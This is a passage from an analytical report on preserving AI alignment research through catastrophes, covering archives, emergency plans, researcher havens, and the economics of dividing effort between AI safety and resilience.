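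The reels hold 21 terabytes, or about 113 gigabytes each, so the alignment dataset would take up less than half a per cent of one reel. One donor considered a deposit in the same mine a simple way to spend money on archives. GitHub's deposit does little to preserve alignment research because it predates the 2022 dataset and most work on current language models. For projects with fewer than 250 stars (marks of approval from users), it also left out binary files (those that aren't plain text) above 100 kilobytes. That rule would exclude trained models and many papers.

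GitHub (2020) also gave smaller selections on film to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and the Stanford Libraries in California, but these libraries and the mine are all in the Northern Hemisphere. After the northern war described earlier, survivors in Australia or Argentina would have to travel to another continent to reach any of them. A few boxes of paper copies in Wellington and Buenos Aires would serve those survivors better.

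### How finders would understand it

A sealed archive can survive intact and still be useless if nobody knows about it. PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* makes this point about GitHub's Svalbard archive and expresses hope that enough pointers to it exist elsewhere in the world. As part of its response to the risk of neglect, GitHub put the reels in a 1.4-tonne steel vault etched with art, so that people who could not read the labels would still recognise something extraordinary. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* takes its title from advice by Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

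Each reel includes a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish, readable without a computer. Most of the remaining data is compressed and written as patterns of tiny squares. IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes of Code* reports the guide's warning that decoding this data by hand would be possible in theory but "very tedious and difficult". GitHub therefore added the "Tech Tree", a mostly readable collection on computers and the technologies behind them, along with the text of Wikipedia in the same five languages. But Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes GitHub's admission that almost all these works already existed and that nobody wrote them for distant readers.

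This problem is worse for an alignment archive. Someone who has never seen a computer would learn nothing from a paper on deception in language models. The archive needs at least one new document that explains in ordinary words what AI is, why its makers thought it was dangerous, and at what stage of technology the other papers become useful. This document could be tested on people who know nothing about computing.

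The people who most need the warning are those who start building computers again, so copies should go beside books on electronics and mathematics, with a short notice inside the books. A_donor was happy to store alignment work alongside manuals for restarting civilisation, but did not want to delay the smaller archive until those manuals were ready. Not waiting seems right, because a publisher can add the notice to later editions.

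### Supplies, triggers and second sites

To survive a disaster, researchers would first need ordinary household supplies. At 2,100 calories a day, a year's supply of rice and beans for one person is about 210 kilograms and costs roughly $250 to $500 before delivery. Water purification tablets for the year would add about $50. In the 2022 forum discussion of nuclear preparation, one commenter estimated the food cost at about $200, but then acknowledged confusing pounds with kilograms. The corrected quantity, 300 pounds, relied on the less realistic assumption that the person would mostly stay in bed.

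Another commenter calculated that even this might not be worth the money. The commenter valued two extra weeks of life at about $4,000, which would justify spending $40 a year if the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent. At the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's lower average rates, the figure would be $2 to $4. But two weeks is a pessimistic estimate of how much longer stored food could keep someone alive. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and a store of food has a one in ten chance of giving its owner thirty more years, the same method would justify about $300 a year, before counting the value of anyone's research.

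Supplies help in a pandemic, a long blackout or the first year of a famine. They do nothing for a person near an explosion, and a nuclear winter could outlast them. Hungry neighbours are another problem. The first commenter proposed keeping the food secret, but persuading the neighbours to store food too would be kinder and probably safer.

Organisations can also prepare staff to act together, and ALLFED's response to the invasion of Ukraine shows how. The charity had written a crisis plan in 2020 and rehearsed events such as a volcanic eruption, a solar storm and a threat to an employee abroad. Staff carried a one-page version that they could fold into a pocket. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the response team met within hours and used a short questionnaire to choose one of four alert levels:

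1. Green meant normal work.
2. Yellow meant that one person would monitor events.
3. Amber called up a small team, at first for five working days.
4. Red committed the whole organisation.

They chose amber, and five people covered leadership, planning, communications, logistics and work with partners while most of their colleagues continued as before. The team was still active three weeks later. It had a live map of staff locations and discussed which events, such as an announcement that NATO would enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, should prompt people to leave major cities in NATO countries.

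An AI safety organisation could copy most of this in a few weeks of staff time. But the account comes from ALLFED itself, and the charity had never had a red alert. Telephones and text messages worked throughout, but they might fail after a nuclear attack. A plan for the alignment field would therefore need meeting places and instructions that people could follow without hearing from anyone.

The main drawback of triggers is false alarms. Suppose that leaving a city raises a researcher's chance of surviving a war from 40 to 90 per cent, that a survivor could do another twenty years of research, and that each false alarm wastes a month. Counting only research time, leaving is worthwhile if the chance of war during that month is above about 0.8 per cent. If work now is ten times as valuable as work after a collapse, because advanced AI is close, the threshold rises to about 8 per cent. On the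 Metaculus forecast discussed earlier, the ordinary monthly chance of a nuclear detonation is only about 0.1 per cent. A good trigger must therefore indicate exceptional danger, unless researchers can work nearly as well elsewhere.

Researchers who already live in safer places don't need a trigger for relocating. In a comment on his own appeal for funds, *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) thought it would make sense for more alignment researchers to live outside NATO cities. ALLFED had people on every continent except Antarctica. A group that already employs people remotely could do this cheaply by letting staff move if they want to, although those who moved would lose daily contact with colleagues and perhaps access to secure computers.

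Named successors matter as much as location. If only one person has a skill, and that person has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a war, the skill will probably be lost. Training a second person who lives in New Zealand and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving raises the chance of keeping the skill to 93 per cent. The second person needs to learn by working on real problems before the disaster. The second site also needs its own copies of files, authority to make decisions and money in a local bank, or it will stop operating when headquarters does.

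### A settlement for researchers

The havens were the most ambitious part of A_donor's proposal. The plan for them has roughly this order:

1. Draw up a list of researchers to give priority. A_donor offered to record requests and considered using a proposed reputation score to rank them.
2. Give each person directions to a haven and, if possible, a reliable driver. They would move early in moments of extreme danger and go home if it passed.
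3. Buy land far from large populations but within practical reach of transport. The site must support enough farming or fishing to produce a surplus.
4. Stock the haven and move some people in before the disaster. They would include farmers and others with practical skills as well as researchers.
5. Agree on strict rules for admission, so that the group doesn't take in more people than it can feed.

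A_donor gave no total cost. If five farming households could support one that doesn't farm, as estimated earlier, ten researchers with families would need fifty farming households. At $200,000 per household for land, housing and equipment, a haven for all 60 households would cost $12 million. A smaller group could live on stored food for a time. Five years of grain and beans for 100 people would weigh about 100 tonnes and cost roughly $100,000 to $250,000 at the prices above, a small part of the budget. Trials could be cheaper. In *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food*, ALLFED asked for $30,000 to demonstrate ways of meeting basic needs after infrastructure collapses.

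A haven would protect researchers from a long war in the Northern Hemisphere and from many collapses of trade or electricity, if they could reach it. In a pandemic, the last researcher to arrive could infect the others. The group could also run short of medicine, lose a harvest or fall out over who does the farm work. The history of planned communities is discouraging. Robert Owen's settlement at New Harmony, Indiana, attracted several respected scientists in the 1820s, but its communal economy broke up after about two years. Some of the scientists stayed and continued their research after it became a more ordinary town.

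There appears to be no public record that anyone built one of A_donor's havens, finished an archive kit or took the job of founder, or that the volunteer chat group "Alignment After A GCR" (global catastrophic risk) produced any results. The lack of a record doesn't prove that no havens were built, because A_donor had warned that they might receive no public updates even if they went well, since attention could do harm. But the archives had no such reason for secrecy. The copy of the plan on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, shows only four later posts and comments linking to it, the last from July 2025.

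One of these, a comment on ALLFED's 2025 appeal, argued that the charity was the group best placed to help alignment researchers survive a nuclear war. ALLFED was then trying to raise $800,000 to avoid halving its budget, after its main funder had turned towards AI safety. It had considered something close to a haven in 2020, when a volunteer scouted a Canadian site with a hydroelectric station large enough to power about 440 homes, but it judged the project outside its remit and took no action.

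### Islands and shelters

Moving to a country that is likely to keep functioning avoids many of these problems. New Zealand already has farmers, hospitals, courts and universities, so researchers there would not have to found a society. The preparations Boyd and Wilson recommend for life without world trade would help everyone there, including researchers. Placing a researcher there would mostly add the expense of a move and a visa, and some lost contact with colleagues.

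An island can also close its border during a pandemic, as New Zealand did in March 2020, keeping Covid-19 largely out for long periods. A closed border would also shut out researchers who waited too long to leave home, which is another reason to have some people there in advance. An island copes less well with a long loss of trade, because imported fuel, medicines and computer parts eventually run out.

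A purpose-built shelter with thick walls and filtered air can keep out fallout, and a crew already isolated inside could avoid an infection that had reached every country. But this requires a large building that may never be needed and a crew who give up normal life to be there when the disaster starts. Few leading researchers would agree to that for years. A shelter also only postpones the need for farms, power and spare parts, so it works best as temporary protection until a society can provide them.

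### A place for the chosen few

A commenter on LessWrong worried about the plan's public image. In films, a privileged group that escapes while everybody else dies is usually the villain. The commenter feared that press coverage would make effective altruists look like a cult, drive talented people away and discourage outsiders from cooperating, but did not think the havens were a bad idea. A_donor hoped that people would see the difference between researchers trying to protect humanity's future and rich people saving themselves, and asked for help presenting the idea.

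Another commenter replied that most of the critics would be dead after a catastrophe. This doesn't answer the objection, because the field's reputation would suffer in the much more likely case that no catastrophe happens. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse, there is a 99 per cent chance that the field would get the bad publicity and never use the haven.

Havens also face a moral objection that better publicity can't resolve. Strict admission rules may force residents to turn away starving people, including the families of those who built the haven. A reputation score would favour well-known writers over a technician with a rare skill, and nobody outside the field would have agreed to the ranking. These problems are much smaller for an archive that anybody can read, or for a researcher who moves to an ordinary town and helps it prepare, which is a good reason to try both before building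 a haven.

A group of living researchers could resume work immediately if industry recovered within ten years, and could teach skills that the papers omit. Some people would still drop the effort to save researchers. The commenter on nuclear preparation who favoured saving information over individuals has a strong case on cost, since papers need no food and can be stored in a hundred places at once.

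The advantage of relying on people rather than paper fades over longer periods. If a small school of researchers has an 80 per cent chance of passing its skills to each new generation, the chance that the skills survive is 41 per cent after four generations, or about a century, and 7 per cent after twelve. It therefore makes most sense to rely on people in a short collapse and on paper records in a long one.

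Preparation could also make people complacent about prevention. The interview *Christian Ruhl on why we're entering a new nuclear age* compares civil defence and efforts to limit a nuclear war to "seatbelts and airbags", which are worth having even though everybody would rather avoid the crash. Archiving alignment papers is unlikely to make any president more willing to risk a war. The more realistic danger is that an AI company's leaders begin to treat a second attempt as an acceptable substitute for getting the first one right. An archive wouldn't justify this, because it could help only people who had survived the failure and were able to start again.

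## When it makes sense to spread effort across several risks

It is partly right that people who want humanity to survive shouldn't put all their effort into one risk. The word "hedge" suggests an analogy with investors, who sensibly avoid putting all their money into one company, but the usual reason for diversifying investments doesn't support spreading effort across risks.

### Why investors diversify

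Investors spread their money because they dislike variance, which is how widely results scatter around their average. Suppose shares in two unrelated companies are each equally likely to double or become worthless. Someone who puts $100,000 into one company ends up with $200,000 or nothing. Splitting the money evenly keeps the average at $100,000 but cuts the chance of losing everything from a half to a quarter. Most people would rather split, because losing their last $100,000 would hurt more than gaining a second $100,000 would help. For the same reason, they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

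Humanity has only one future and must survive every danger in it, so avoiding a pandemic can't make up for extinction by AI. If survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, a survival chance of *S* gives an average of *S* and a variance of *S*(1 − *S*). Because the variance depends only on *S*, nobody can lower it without changing the chance of survival.

Someone who only wants the highest chance of survival therefore gains nothing from predictable results. If one programme would certainly raise the chance from 80 to 82 per cent, and another is equally likely to raise it to 85 per cent or do nothing, this person should choose the second, because it gives 82.5 per cent overall. Likewise, a hedge is worth only as much as it raises the chance of survival on average. In the worked example, a preservation project lowered existential risk by about 3 in 10,000. That figure already includes the cases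 in which the main plan fails, so giving the project extra value for helping in those cases would count that help twice.

### Diminishing returns

A better reason to spread effort is that the best opportunities run out. The first million dollars spent on a risk can fund the most promising projects, but the hundredth million has to go to weaker ones. At some point, the next dollar does more good when spent on a smaller risk that few people work on.

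If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

*S* = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ),

where *r*ᵢ is the chance that risk *i* destroys humanity. Let *x*ᵢ be the spending on that risk, and suppose that *r*ᵢ falls by *k*ᵢ with each e-fold increase in spending, which means multiplying it by about 2.7. Going from $10 million to $27 million then buys the same reduction as going from $1 million to $2.7 million. The next dollar lowers the risk by *k*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ, and raises *S* by a proportion *k*ᵢ / (*x*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)). If that quantity were higher for one risk than for another, moving a dollar to it would improve humanity's chances. The best split therefore makes it equal for all of them:

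*k*₁ / (*x*₁(1 − *r*₁)) = *k*₂ / (*x*₂(1 − *r*₂)).

For example, suppose the larger risk is 10 per cent and falls by 2 percentage points each time spending on it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), while the smaller risk is 2 per cent and falls by 0.2 points. Spending on the larger and smaller risks should then be in the ratio of 2/0.9 to 0.2/0.98, or 2.22 to 0.20, so the smaller risk should get about $8.4 million of a $100 million budget. Cutting that to $1 million and spending the difference on the larger risk would lower the chance of survival from 88.2 to about 88.0 per cent.

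The split depends much more on how much money reduces each risk than on how large the risk is, so a huge risk that money cannot reduce should get nothing. If the larger risk were 20 per cent instead of 10, the smaller one's share of spending would fall only from 8.4 to 7.5 per cent. But if the smaller risk fell by 1 percentage point per e-fold increase in spending instead of 0.2, its share would rise to about 31 per cent.

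Not knowing *k* is not in itself a reason to diversify. If the smaller risk's *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2 and the best split is the same. The best split would change only if somebody could learn the true value before spending the money, which is a reason to fund research or a small trial first.

The rule also assumes that the first few dollars spent on any risk that responds to money are extremely productive, so every such risk gets a share. Some real projects achieve nothing until they are nearly complete. For example, a half-built haven protects nobody, and radio transmitters are useless without receivers. If a project needs $5 million before it achieves anything, a field should either fund it fully or not at all. There are published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety and resilience, but their ranges are very wide.

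### How one risk changes the value of reducing another

The factor 1 − *r* matters little when risks are small, but a lot when one of them is very large. With independent risks of 90 and 10 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. Removing the smaller risk raises that chance to 10 per cent, a gain of 1 percentage point. Removing the larger raises it to 90 per cent, a gain of 81 points, although the larger risk is only nine times the size of the smaller. Toby Ord discusses this effect in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

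Success against one risk also makes work on the others more valuable. Once the larger risk is gone, removing the smaller one raises the chance of survival from 90 to 100 per cent, ten times the gain it would have brought at the start. Someone who thinks AI will very probably destroy humanity therefore has less reason to work on nuclear war than someone who expects the AI transition to go well.

At the risk levels in the budget example, the effect is slight. Removing the 2 per cent risk adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of survival if the 10 per cent risk remains, and 2 points if it doesn't. Someone would have to be very pessimistic about AI for this argument alone to remove much of the value of work on other dangers.

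Real risks are seldom independent. If the 10 per cent risk comes true only in worlds where the 90 per cent risk would have killed everyone anyway, removing it achieves nothing. If it comes true only in the worlds that would otherwise have survived, removing it raises the chance of survival from 0 to 10 per cent. Nuclear war and AI probably fall somewhere in between. A race to build superintelligence could cause both catastrophes, which suggests some overlap, but a world that manages AI well could still have a nuclear war over something else. Shared causes are also a reason to look for measures that reduce several risks at once, such as reliable communication between rival governments.

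### Disasters that leave people poorer

The survival formula treats every catastrophe as final, but most disasters that hedging is meant for would leave survivors with much less than before. Martin and Pindyck (2015) model such losses in *Averting Catastrophes*. In their economic model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, and each strike permanently cuts what people can consume by some fraction. Society can prevent any kind of catastrophe by paying a permanent tax. The model assumes that a given loss hurts people more when they are already poor.

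In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. If only one threatened, people would give up as much as 33 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If both threatened, they would give up as much as 40 per cent to prevent either one, because the other would leave them poorer and make any further loss more painful. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both, rather than 80 per cent, the sum of the two separate amounts. If prevention costs 35 per cent for each, preventing either one looks worthwhile by itself. After paying for one, however, people would give up only 33 per cent of what remains to prevent the other, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

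The paper's main result is a general rule for such choices. Let *B*ᵢ be the benefit of preventing catastrophe *i* and *K*ᵢ the cost, both measured by their effect on welfare. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*ᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + *K*ᵢ)).

When society prevents several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply, so it can be a mistake to start with the project that looks best and work down the list. In one example, preventing the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and preventing each of two others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, for a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third gives the highest score, 1.41.

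Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven catastrophes, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and extreme climate change, using estimates they describe as speculative. Preventing each one passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy was to prevent all but earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, the best policy added the climate catastrophe but dropped bioterrorism and storms.

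These results apply only when the costs are large compared with the whole economy, or when many small projects add up to a large cost. A $12 million haven is far too small, and even hardening the world's power grids, at around $100 billion, would cost about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. For small projects, the usual rule holds that anything whose benefit exceeds its cost is worth doing. A society that followed this rule could usually pay for both AI safety and resilience. People in the field have to choose between them because their budgets are small, so a project's value to them depends on what else the money could do.

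In the paper's model of partial prevention, the best policy makes some effort on every risk if the first reductions in each are cheap and further ones cost more and more. If each further reduction instead costs the same share of what people have left, the best policy normally prevents some catastrophes completely and ignores the rest, though it may partly prevent one. A long list of dangers therefore justifies spreading effort only if costs rise as in the first case. The model can also treat two dangers as one if a single measure prevents both. Planning for food that needs little sunlight could partly address two dangers in this way, since it would help after either a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

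### When other existential risks stay high

In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers make preventing a given catastrophe more valuable because they could leave people poorer. Existential risks make it less valuable, since there might be nobody left to benefit. The philosopher David Thorstad therefore argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think existential risk is high should value reducing it less than they usually do.

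His starting point is a simple model in which each century of human life has value *v* and each century brings the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth if *r* is 20 per cent, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*, and getting through is worth *v*/*r*, which counts this century and everything after it. The product is

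*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent, because the level of risk cancels out. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk was 20 per cent and half a century if it was 2 per cent.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the idea to a single risk among many. He starts with a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 per cent of its level. On one of their three estimates of that risk, the programme costs between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saves. But this leaves out every other way humanity could die out. If total existential risk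 is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably kill the people the programme had saved, or their descendants. If total risk is only 1 per cent a century, the cost stays close to the original estimate.

Those figures apply if the programme lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, Thorstad puts the cost at $35,000 to $100,000, assuming a total risk of 20 per cent. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

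The most important reply is that risk may be high now and very low later, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent a century from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries under his model. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short dangerous period is weak. People who expect aligned AI to prevent wars and pandemics have a reason to disagree, although MacAskill doubts that it would prevent them soon.

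Rethink Priorities, a research group, extended the model to 20 combinations of future risk and future value and found very large benefits in only some of them. How long a measure lasts also matters a great deal. A later government might repeal a law on AI after five years, while a shield against asteroids could protect people for thousands of years.

Risk in later centuries has little effect on the choice between working on AI safety and working to prevent nuclear war. If two projects each cut this century's total risk by one percentage point, later dangers reduce the value of both equally. Later risk matters more when comparing such projects with work that helps people soon. Resilience measures that prevent a famine save lives within a few years, and that benefit remains even if humanity dies out a few centuries later. High lasting risk therefore weakens the case for storing alignment papers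 for a distant civilisation more than the case for planning how to feed people after a war.

### The field and the individual

Diminishing returns give a whole field reason to spread its effort across several risks, but they give a small donor much less reason to do so, because a small donation barely changes the returns to further funding.

The best split of the $100 million budget gave $91.6 million to the larger risk and $8.4 million to the smaller. Suppose that existing donors instead give $96 million and $4 million. The next dollar then does about 2.2 times as much good on the smaller risk. Somebody with $10,000 should give all of it to that risk, because $10,000 is far too little to even out the difference. Dividing the gift 92 to 8, as the field should divide its total, would put most of it where it does less good. Only a donor with more than about $4.8 million could give enough to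 the smaller risk to make the next dollar equally useful on both, and would then need to divide the rest.

The same logic can mislead people who act at the same time. If a thousand donors each notice the gap and each give $10,000 to the smaller risk, its budget rises to $14 million, about $5 million more than it would get under the best split of the new total. They can avoid this by announcing their plans, or by giving to a shared fund whose managers can see all donations. A very large funder has to plan at the level of the whole field, because its grants change what the next dollar can achieve.

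An individual researcher has even less reason to split their time between risks. If researchers were divided in the same proportions as money, about eight in a field of 100 should work on the smaller risk, but having all 100 spend 8 per cent of their week on it would not help. Switching between subjects takes time, and most of them would never learn the second one properly. The eight should be those who lose least by moving. A crop scientist can probably do more for food supply in a nuclear winter than for alignment, even if alignment is more important overall.

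If the field has neglected the archive, a few people should work on it while almost everybody else continues as before. Being unsure which cause is best doesn't change that. A donor who gives AI safety a 60 per cent chance of being the better choice and resilience a 40 per cent chance should compare their average benefits and usually give the whole sum to the cause with the higher average.

### Uncertainty about worldviews

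Some uncertainty is harder to average, such as disagreement about how much future generations matter and whether helping people alive now should come first. If someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a view on which AI safety is worth a thousand times as much as anything else, that view determines the result of a simple average. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit its whole budget to one view merely because the stakes are highest under that view. It set out to give substantial support to the best work according to each of several plausible views, an approach it called worldview diversification.

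The main objection to fixed shares is that nobody knows how to set them. If the different views' values can be compared on a common scale, a donor can average them and doesn't need fixed shares. If they can't, a 50–50 split is as arbitrary as an 80–20 one.

Giving each view a fixed share of the money can also lead to a result that is worse on every view than an available alternative. Suppose AI safety scores 10 on a view that stresses future generations and 0 on a view that stresses people alive now, while malaria prevention scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Splitting the money evenly between the two causes scores 5 on each view. If planning for food shortages scores 7 on both, spending all the money on it would score 7 on each, so followers of the two views would do better to agree on that shared project than to take half the money each.

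General resilience is a natural candidate for such an agreement, since it could save many people now alive and might also protect humanity's long-term future. An archive of alignment research is a much weaker candidate, because nearly all of its benefit would go to people who live after a collapse. The people who value it most are therefore largely those who already value AI safety for the sake of future generations, and their choice between the archive and other AI safety work depends on which would be more effective.

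### The wish to have made a difference

A donor may also split a gift out of fear that it will achieve nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give the example of Mustafa, who has $1,000 for charity. He is considering two health charities and thinks each has an even chance of doing no lasting good. Giving to both cuts the chance that his money is wasted from 50 to perhaps 25 per cent, but slightly lowers the expected benefit, because he thinks one charity is somewhat better.

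This resembles an investor's caution, except that investors worry about their total wealth, while Mustafa worries about his own contribution, a tiny part of the good in the world. Greaves and colleagues argue that such a preference conflicts with benevolence, the wish for things to go better, whoever is responsible.

One argument uses a coin toss. If nobody acts, the world will have a value of 10 after heads and 0 after tails. The first option adds 10 in either case, giving a world worth 20 or 10. The second adds nothing after heads and 21 after tails, giving a world worth 10 or 21. Both options offer an even chance of a world worth 10, but the better outcome is worth 21 under the second option and 20 under the first. Yet a person who strongly dislikes making no difference will choose the first, because it is certain to add something.

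Another argument is that people can do worse as a group when each wants to be sure of making a personal difference. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives. If both choose the safe project to be sure of making a difference themselves, they also save four lives but do some harm. An AI safety researcher and a nuclear policy researcher could make the same mistake if each avoided the most promising work because it would probably fail.

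A dislike of unclear odds can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, two people bet on opposite colours, and each winning bet saves lives. They can draw from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mixture, where each win saves slightly more lives. If both use the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win. Each may still prefer the urn with known odds, but if both choose it, they save fewer lives in total.

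The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests ways to repair such preferences. One is to stop treating inaction as the special baseline for measuring what people achieve. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and they accept that it may come from a wish for a meaningful life. But they doubt that it makes sense for someone who gives in order to help others.

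Even for people who keep this preference, it gives little reason to divide money between existential risks. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the chance that a gift makes the difference is the amount by which it raises the chance of survival. To maximize that amount, a small donor should give everything to the best opportunity, as should a donor without the preference. A donor who wants to be nearly sure of helping somebody should leave the field. Hilary Greaves made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, saying that one person's work on extinction risk has a minuscule chance of making the difference.

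### Keeping skills for later

A field might also fund some work that is not the best use of money today, to preserve skills it may need later. Priorities can change quickly after a political crisis or a new scientific result, and funding can shift much faster than people can learn. If each experienced person can train one newcomer a year, a group of five grows to 40 in three years. Starting from a single expert, reaching 40 would take more than five years. If nobody had kept the skill, the field would first have to find or produce a teacher.

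Paying for five people instead of one therefore saves more than two years if the field needs a larger group. Whether that is worth the salaries depends on how likely that need is and how much those two years would matter. If the chance is 10 per cent and the extra people cost $600,000 a year for five years, the total is $3 million, so the faster response has to be worth at least $30 million when it is needed.

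The main objection is that others may already be maintaining the skills. Nuclear policy has employed specialists for decades, so AI safety funders gain little by keeping a few more in reserve. The case is stronger for very small fields, such as producing food without sunlight, where losing one organisation could scatter most of the people who know how to do it. The staff also need real problems to work on, or they will lose the skills they are paid to keep.

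Short AI timelines weaken this reason for spreading effort. If the transition will be over in two years, a new group would barely have finished training, and the same salaries could fund alignment research while it still matters. Over 24 years, researchers will probably change their priorities several times, and a few people who can teach a neglected subject could save them years of delay.

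## Cost-effectiveness estimates that compare resilience with AI safety

Two papers by the same four authors compare a dollar spent on resilience with a dollar spent on AI safety. One is about the loss of electricity and industry, the other about the loss of sunlight. Both estimate that the first dollars are more cost-effective when spent on resilience, but their results for whole programmes depend heavily on whose guesses are used.

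### Pricing a plan for the loss of industry

In their 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the cost of the shortwave radio network ($5 million), tested instructions for living without industry, and government plans. The instructions would explain how to treat water, build a wood-burning stove or convert a light vehicle so that a large animal can pull it, and untrained people would test them first. Planners would work out where city dwellers should go for water, shelter and food. This planning might cost $1 million to $30 million. The whole programme costs about $30 million in the first model, which combines Denkenberger's inputs with a conference poll, and $50 million in the second, which uses Sandberg's inputs.

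Nobody can put a figure on the value of humanity's long-term future, so the authors measure benefits as a share of it. Multiplying the average inputs shows roughly how this works. Sandberg put the yearly chance of a global loss of industry at 0.09 per cent and expected the preparations to last 20 years. He thought such a loss would destroy 7 per cent of the future's value, and that the programme would prevent 3 per cent of that damage. So the benefit is

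0.0009 × 20 × 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.000038,

or about 8 × 10⁻¹³ of the future per dollar. At a rate of 10⁻¹² per dollar, it would take a trillion dollars to save a whole future. The first model's averages are 0.3 per cent a year, 25 years, 16 per cent and 40 per cent, which give about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, some 200 times as much.

Each input has a range instead of a single value. Software drew 32,000 sets of inputs from these ranges and calculated the benefit for each set. The 95th percentile of the results is 8,000 times the 5th in the first model and 80 times the 5th in Sandberg's. Such wide spreads are normal when several uncertain numbers are multiplied. Most of the inputs follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. If four independent inputs of this kind each have a 95th percentile ten times their 5th, their product has a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th.

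The value of the next dollar also depends on how much others have already spent. The authors assumed logarithmic returns, as in the division of a budget between two risks above, so the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to total spending so far. They estimated that less than $100,000 had gone directly into this work, mostly as volunteers' time, which made the next dollar worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth dollar.

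### The AI safety estimate

The model for AI safety came from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared causes for donors, and from two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, list its inputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the damage AI would do to the long-term future. The authors combined a 16 per cent total existential risk this century, with about a quarter of it from AI, and a separate direct estimate of 8 per cent for AI. Weighted two to one, these give about 5.4 per cent.
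2. Estimate how much one more researcher reduces that risk. If doubling all AI safety work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes, and 500 people will be in the field when dangerous systems arrive, one extra person averts 3 per cent divided by 500. The authors multiplied this by 1.4, because the first person added does more good than the last.
3. Allow for growth. Each researcher who joins today brings the eventual total up by 2.3, counting that researcher.
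4. Divide by the cost of a researcher's career, about $6 million.

Multiplying these averages gives about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the future per dollar. The least certain input is the 3 per cent in the second step, which has a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent and no experiment to narrow it. In the papers, the result applies to the next dollar after the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety.

### Food without sunlight

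The 2022 paper uses the same method for nuclear winter and other disasters that cut harvests. The money would pay for planning, research and pilot plants for foods that need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper again uses two models, one based partly on a survey of catastrophic-risk researchers and the other on Sandberg's judgement.

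The average yearly chance of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6 per cent in the survey model and 0.5 per cent in Sandberg's. Survey respondents thought such a war would destroy 42 per cent of the future's value, and that the programme would prevent 30 per cent of that damage. Sandberg's figures were 7 and 20 per cent. He expected the preparations to cost $40 million and remain useful for about 75 years, compared with $80 million and 20 years in the survey model.

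The table gives the average value of a dollar spent on resilience as a multiple of the average for AI safety. The percentage in brackets is the model's probability that resilience does more good.

| Model | Next dollar | Whole programme | Last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, poll and Denkenberger | 5,000 (over 99%) | 100 (95%) | 20 (88%) |
| Industry, Sandberg | 20 (99%) | 0.2 (76%) | 0.05 (50%) |
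| Food, survey | 400 (98%) | 20 (92%) | 6 (84%) |
| Food, Sandberg | 100 (99%) | 10 (97%) | 4 (93%) |

In the second row, Sandberg's industry programme has a 76 per cent chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety, but on average it does only a fifth as much good per dollar. This is possible because the AI estimates have a long upper tail, so in a few of the 32,000 draws AI safety is more cost-effective by an enormous margin.

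Somebody who wants to do the most good on average should go by the multiples, which favour AI safety over the whole of Sandberg's industry programme. The authors trust the percentages more, because a small change in the tail can greatly change an average. That is a reason to doubt both averages, but it doesn't make the more frequent winner the better choice. An option that usually loses the comparison can still do more good on average if it does enough good when it wins.

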